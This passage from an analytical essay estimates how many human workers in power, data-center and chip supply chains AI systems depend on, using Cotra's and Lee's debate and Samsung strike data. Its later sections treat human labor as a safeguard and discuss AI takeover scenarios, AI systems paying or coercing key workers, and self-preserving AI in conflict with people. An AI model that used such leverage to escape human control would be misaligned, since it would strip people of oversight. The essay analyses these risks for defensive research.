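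An AI company that built its own power plant to avoid the regional grid would need a generator step-up transformer, which raises the plant's output voltage for transmission, unless it could use the power at the generators' output voltage. According to Reliamag, these transformers took an average of 143 weeks to arrive in mid-2025, longer than ordinary power transformers. A delay of nearly three years is serious in a ten-year forecast but short compared with the life of a grid.

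### Telling a delay from a barrier

As old plant wears out, owners can replace it with equipment better suited to machines if they are free to choose a different design. Grid owners are only partly free to do so, because they rarely replace everything at once. A new transformer has to fit the old pole and wires, and when the pole rots, the new pole has to fit the transformer. After 70 years, every part could be new while the layout still suited a worker in a bucket truck. Such a layout isn't necessarily permanent, but changing it gradually means paying for adapters between old and new equipment. AT&T got around a similar problem with semi-mechanical switchboards that connected manual exchanges to automatic ones.

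The two historical cases can't settle whether a permanent barrier exists, because the new machines were eventually adopted in both. They do show how hard it is to predict the outcome partway through a transition. At a congressional hearing in 1940, a witness warned that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years", but it took 38 years. Only 7 percent of small towns had any dial service in 1940, so someone who looked only at those towns might have concluded that their operators would never be replaced.

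National totals won't help much either, because in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations a permanent human role looks the same as a temporary one for 75 years. Comparing sites of different ages should show the difference sooner. Suppose operators recorded technician visits per 1,000 servers in each data center's third year. If sites that opened in 2026 needed 200 visits, those from 2031 needed 100 and those from 2036 needed 30, the old sites would be keeping people in work, and that work would disappear as the sites were retired. If the newest sites still needed 180 visits, after ten years in which operators could have designed them for robots, the age of the plant would be a poor explanation. People would still be needed because machines couldn't do the repairs.

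What owners buy to replace worn-out equipment is also evidence of whether they expect robots to service it. In the pumping-station example, the company ought to choose the layout for robots as soon as it has to replace the station. If utilities kept ordering equipment that only people could service, even though the alternative cost little more and fitted the network, that would show they didn't expect robots to do the work during the next 40 years.

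In the debate with Cotra, Lee said he would watch humanoids in particular. If robotics advanced quickly but firms made very few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people still had an essential role. If humanoids filled a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so. Cotra disagreed because she would also count specialized machines that took over parts of AI's supply chain.

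Lee's indicator seems better for old plant. Specialized machines work best at sites laid out for them, so they could spread for years without changing anything at a substation built in 1975. If humanoids did repairs there with no crew on call, owners would no longer have to wait for the substation to wear out before automating the work.

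## How many people AI systems would still need

The number of people employed in physical infrastructure doesn't show whether AI systems need them. Robots could take over most maintenance and still leave AI systems dependent on the few people who did the rest. Millions of people could also keep their jobs in power plants and data centers long after machines could do the work alone, as Restrepo expects.

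### Three measures of dependence

Three quantities matter more than the payroll: how many people hold tasks that no machine can take over, how quickly others could replace them, and how long the system runs before their absence stops it. If replacing a group takes a time *r* and the system runs without the group for a time *t*, their departure stops it for

*r* − *t*,

or not at all if *t* is longer than *r*. Two invented groups illustrate the difference from a headcount.

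| | Filter changers | Specialists in one chip-making machine |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Time to train replacements | 2 weeks | 5 years |
| Time the system runs without them | 3 months | 1 year |
| Stoppage if they all quit | none | 4 years |

A company could replace all one million filter changers before the filters clogged, if another million people wanted the work. But if the 300 specialists quit, chip production would stop for four years.

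If every human died, only machines could take over their work. Suppose it took two years to build enough robots to change the filters. The filters would clog after three months, 21 months before the robots were ready. AI systems would therefore need people to change filters, but no individual filter changer would have any bargaining power, because other people could replace them.

### Two guesses and no count

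Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She finds it plausible that the number could fall to thousands, who would do odd jobs while millions of robots did the rest. Lee expects the number to stay far higher than that because the remaining work is so scattered, though he doesn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the number of people needed depends on whether sites can share crews. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If AI systems relied on 20,000 sites that each needed someone present at all times, they would need 100,000 people. If 20 sites could share each crew, as in the earlier standby example, 5,000 would be enough. Cotra's figure of thousands of people is plausible only if most sites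 can wait for a crew to travel, or need no people at all.

Cotra also doesn't say whether her tens of millions include the people who grow food and provide medical care for the line crews. If they don't, the total could be several times larger.

### What the payrolls contain

The energy industry employed 76 million people in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Of these, 22.6 million worked in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage, Balkan Green Energy News reports in *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*. But a third of these power workers, more than 7 million, build and install equipment, as Batteries International reports from the same IEA study. If they stopped work, the grid would stop growing long before it stopped supplying electricity.

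That leaves about 15 million people, who mostly serve homes and businesses that have nothing to do with AI. If data centers used 2 percent of the world's electricity, their proportional share would be 300,000 workers. That figure could easily be too low, because a power line needs a crew even if a data center uses only a little of its power. But 15 million is probably far too high, since AI systems could do without the lines that serve only homes.

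Uptime Institute (2020) forecast that data centers would need nearly 2.3 million full-time staff in 2025, in more than 230 kinds of job. The forecast covers data centers of all types and sizes, so it provides little information about staffing at AI data centers in particular.

Chip companies publish firmer numbers. Samsung has roughly 78,000 chip employees (The Straits Times, *Samsung chip employees to get $432,000 average bonus under strike deal*, 2026), and SK hynix has about 35,000 employees (Nam, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*, 2026). Together they make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips (AP, *Samsung's Union Puts off Strike After Reaching Wage Deal with Company*). If other makers need as many people per chip, the whole memory industry employs about 170,000. That estimate is inflated by Samsung employees who make other kinds of chips, but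 it also leaves out everyone who supplies the factories.

Electricity, data centers and memory chips together employ about 25 million people, which fits Cotra's guess. But this is still a payroll count, so the match only weakly supports her number.

Replacing these people would be slow in some jobs. In a 2025 survey by the Uptime Institute, 37 percent of data-center operators named hiring as one of their two greatest challenges. The IEA found that more than half of the energy firms, unions and educators it surveyed had critical hiring problems. For every young worker who enters, 1.4 workers are approaching retirement in grid jobs and 1.7 in nuclear power, compared with 1.2 in the whole economy. However, the IEA also estimates that two-thirds of oil and gas supply workers could move readily into other energy jobs with some retraining. Employers would also pay much more in an emergency, so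 we can't infer from a shortage at current pay how long replacement would take then.

### How long each part runs alone

Strikes give some evidence of how long factories can run without their workers. On April 23, 2026, many Samsung workers attended a protest over pay and then skipped the overnight shift. According to union figures reported in Reuters' *Samsung Chip Output Plunges Overnight on Workers' Strike* (2026), memory output fell 18 percent during that shift, and output at Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, fell 58 percent.

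The union had an interest in reporting large numbers. All About Industries' *Dispute Over Bonus Payments Leads to General Strike at Samsung* describes the figures as falls in the number of wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) moving through the factories, and a factory that moves fewer wafers for one night may catch up later. The gap between the two businesses may still reflect a difference in how much human attention they need. Foundries make many different designs in smaller quantities, so their lines may need more, which would fit Combemale and colleagues' finding that automation increases with production volume.

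The union then planned an 18-day strike. AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026) reported that Tom Hsu of the research firm TrendForce expected memory production to stay at full capacity because the factories are so automated. Analysts quoted a month earlier in TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) had expected a loss of 3 to 4 percent of the output of DRAM, the working memory in computers. All About Industries reported that production might need two to three weeks after the strike to return to normal. The union called off the strike after reaching a deal, so these forecasts were never tested.

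Some staff would have stayed in the factories even during the strike, because a court had ordered the unions not to interfere with work that protects the equipment and the wafers. *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks* (송, 2026) reports that about 7,000 employees would have had to stay on duty. That is 9 percent of Samsung's chip staff. The union's lawyers argued that holiday staffing, with fewer than 7,000 people, would satisfy the order, but Samsung disagreed, according to Segye Ilbo's *핵심설비 손상은 회복할 수 없는 손해”… 파업방식 직접 제약*.

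Seven thousand is a useful estimate of the number of people needed to prevent damage to idle chip factories, though both sides had reasons to skew it. Many of their colleagues could presumably do the same jobs, so it isn't a count of irreplaceable people.

The AI Impacts estimate for GPUs and Microsoft's undersea servers suggest that chips in a data center can last for years without human help, though the undersea servers got their power from shore. Cooling is less dependable, and a cooling failure at Microsoft's Australian site led to a partial shutdown the same day.

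| Part of the supply chain | How long it runs without people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Output falls within one shift, by an uncertain amount | Union figures from one night |
| Installed GPUs | Five to seven years | AI Impacts' estimate |
| Servers in a sealed container | At least two years | Microsoft's trial |
| Data-center cooling | Less than a day after a bad fault | One incident |
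| Power grid | Hours after a storm, possibly months in calm weather | Inference from how lines fail |

A data center can run only until an essential part fails. If its GPUs would last six years but its only power line fails after four months, it runs for four months. A second line or an on-site power plant could extend that time far more than better chips would.

### Restarting the chip industry from its manuals

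Lee estimates that restarting the chip factories without their workers might take decades, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down. For example, a particular machine may need certain settings to avoid a problem, and he says thousands of people in Taiwan handle details this specific.

The O-ring formula helps explain why small gaps in knowledge could matter. Suppose a chip takes 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. Experienced workers who get each step right 99.99 percent of the time would produce a working chip 95 percent of the time. Newcomers who follow the manual and get each step right 99 percent of the time would produce a working chip less than 1 percent of the time.

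Cotra's first reply is that firms would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge. This is convincing for adjustments that engineers make every day at a computer, since each one can leave a record, and Malik's network-repair agents learned partly from such records. The reply is less convincing for a fault that one engineer has seen twice in her career, because an AI system would have little to learn from and the firm would save little money by training it to handle the fault.

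Her second reply is that AI systems could relearn the work by trial and error, and she expects them to be much better at this within ten years.

Whether trial and error is fast enough depends on how long the existing chips last. Suppose a batch of wafers takes three months to go through a factory, and GPUs last six years with their ages evenly spread. If an AI system needed 40 rounds of trials, the work would take ten years, and the last GPU would fail after six. Running many experiments at once and measuring the wafers partway through might cut this to eight rounds. The work would then take two years, and two-thirds of the GPUs would still work. Intelligence could greatly reduce the number of rounds, but it would do less to shorten each one.

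A company could test this by giving a shut-down chip production line and its manuals to an AI system and a team with no experience making chips. If they matched the line's previous share of working chips within a year, Lee's estimate of decades would look far too long. If they were still producing mostly scrap after five years, both of Cotra's replies would be hard to defend.

### Expertise through an earpiece

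AI systems might stop needing experts well before they stop needing people. In one version of Cotra's weaker milestone, a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could sustain an AI population. Lee agrees that this kind of AI-directed labor could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse to live that way.

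This milestone shortens the time it takes to replace people but doesn't reduce the number needed. If guidance cut the training of the 300 chip specialists from five years to two months, a company could replace them well within the year that the system can run without them. The company would still need 300 people, but it could hire almost anyone.

Some skills are harder to teach through an earpiece. An AI system can tell a beginner which bolt to loosen, but it can't give her the balance to work at the top of a pole or the feel of a connector that isn't fully in. High-voltage work is also too dangerous for beginners to learn much by making mistakes. The IEA finds that current uses of AI do little to ease the shortage of technical workers in energy, so there is no sign yet of beginners taking over these jobs on a large scale.

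An employer could easily test this milestone by giving the same 100 kinds of repair to trained technicians and to beginners with two weeks' training and an AI guide, then comparing the time, failures and injuries. The technicians would be replaceable even if the beginners were slower, as long as the beginners finished before the equipment failed.

### What residual work is worth as a safeguard

People may be able to influence AI systems that need them by refusing to work. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, calls this a form of bargaining and suggests that humanity might deliberately delay self-sustaining AI to keep that influence. He warns that the delay could cause conflict if the AI systems are meant to preserve themselves. He also estimates that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from asking language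 models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies.

Refusing to work gives people leverage only if they are hard to replace and free to refuse. Samsung's workers had considerable leverage, and after a deal that averted a strike, chip employees could expect an average bonus of 509 million won (about $340,000) for 2026.

Their freedom to refuse was limited, though. Each union faced a fine of 100 million won (about $70,000) a day if it broke the court order. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) reports that the government could also have banned the strike for 30 days through emergency arbitration. *법원, 삼성바이오 노조 2차 총파업 제동⋯쟁의 제한 공정 9개로 확대* (전, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court raised the number of processes that workers at the drug maker Samsung Biologics must keep running during a strike from three to nine. Rules like these could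 also apply to workers who wanted to stop production because they feared the AI systems they were helping to supply.

The bonus deal also split the workers. About 18,000 left Samsung's largest union because chip employees would get bonuses up to 100 times as large as those of smartphone staff, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). An employer, or an AI system with money, may not need to satisfy every worker if it can pay those whose work matters most.

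That becomes easier as their number falls. Suppose production needs several separate skills, and four people have each skill. Production continues if, for every skill, at least one of the four is willing to work. The table gives the chance that production continues if each person decides independently.

| Chance that each person refuses | 500 skills (2,000 people) | 50 skills (200 people) | 5 skills (20 people) |
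|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 30% | 2% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% | almost zero | 4% | 72% |

If half the people refuse, production that needs 500 skills almost certainly stops, while production that needs five probably continues. Pay and threats also make each person less likely to refuse, and both are easier to apply to 20 people than to 2,000. In reality, people don't decide independently. A union or shared alarm could lead all four holders of a skill to refuse together, which would make even a small group much more powerful.

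Workers' leverage also depends on how soon their refusal to work takes effect. If every chip worker stopped for a year, five-sixths of the GPUs would still be running at the end, assuming GPUs last six years and their ages are evenly spread. Chip companies would lose money within days, so chip workers have much more power over their employers than over AI systems already in operation. Workers who maintain power and cooling could affect those systems sooner.

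Cotra worries that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who are coerced or choose to help could be enough to make an AI takeover possible. In her essay on self-sufficient AI, she adds that AI systems might take over and keep control while still relying on people for physical tasks. The need for human workers therefore protects people better against extinction than against a loss of control, since an AI system that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive but not necessarily to let them make decisions.

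AI-directed labor would weaken this safeguard further. A skilled crew can bargain because its replacements would need years of training. If untrained people could do the work by following an AI's instructions through an earpiece, the crew's refusal would matter only if nearly everyone else refused too.

### A map of the supply chain

Cotra has called for a detailed map of AI's supply chain that shows what people do, what robots do, and how many people AI systems need, so that researchers can track the number over time. To measure dependence, the map would have to list each task and record, for example:

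| For each task | Example: replacing a substation transformer |
|---|---|
| People who can do it, and where | 400, in 12 regions |
| Time for other people to replace them | 3 years |
| The same with AI guidance | 4 months |
| Time for machines to replace them | no machine exists |
| Time until their absence stops an AI data center | 8 months |

These entries are invented. With these numbers, AI guidance would already make this crew replaceable by other people, though not by machines.

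Companies could estimate run times from strikes, holiday staffing and planned drills in which technicians stay out of a data center until something fails. The map could leave out tasks that could go undone for ten years without stopping anything, which would keep it from covering the whole economy. Operators would probably have to give the details to a regulator in confidence, since a public list of the most critical tasks would help saboteurs.

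Researchers would need to repeat the map every year, because the trend would be more informative than the first total. Suppose that after five years the power, data-center and chip industries still employed 25 million people, but the number of workers whose absence would stop AI systems before machines could take over their work had fallen from 10 million to 100,000. Cotra's forecast would look much more likely, even though few people had lost their jobs. If this second number stayed near 10 million while robots spread quickly, the result would support Lee's view.

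The map should also identify the smallest group of people who could stop AI systems within a month by refusing to work, allowing for others who could replace them. AI guidance could make every such group replaceable, even while AI systems still needed millions of people.
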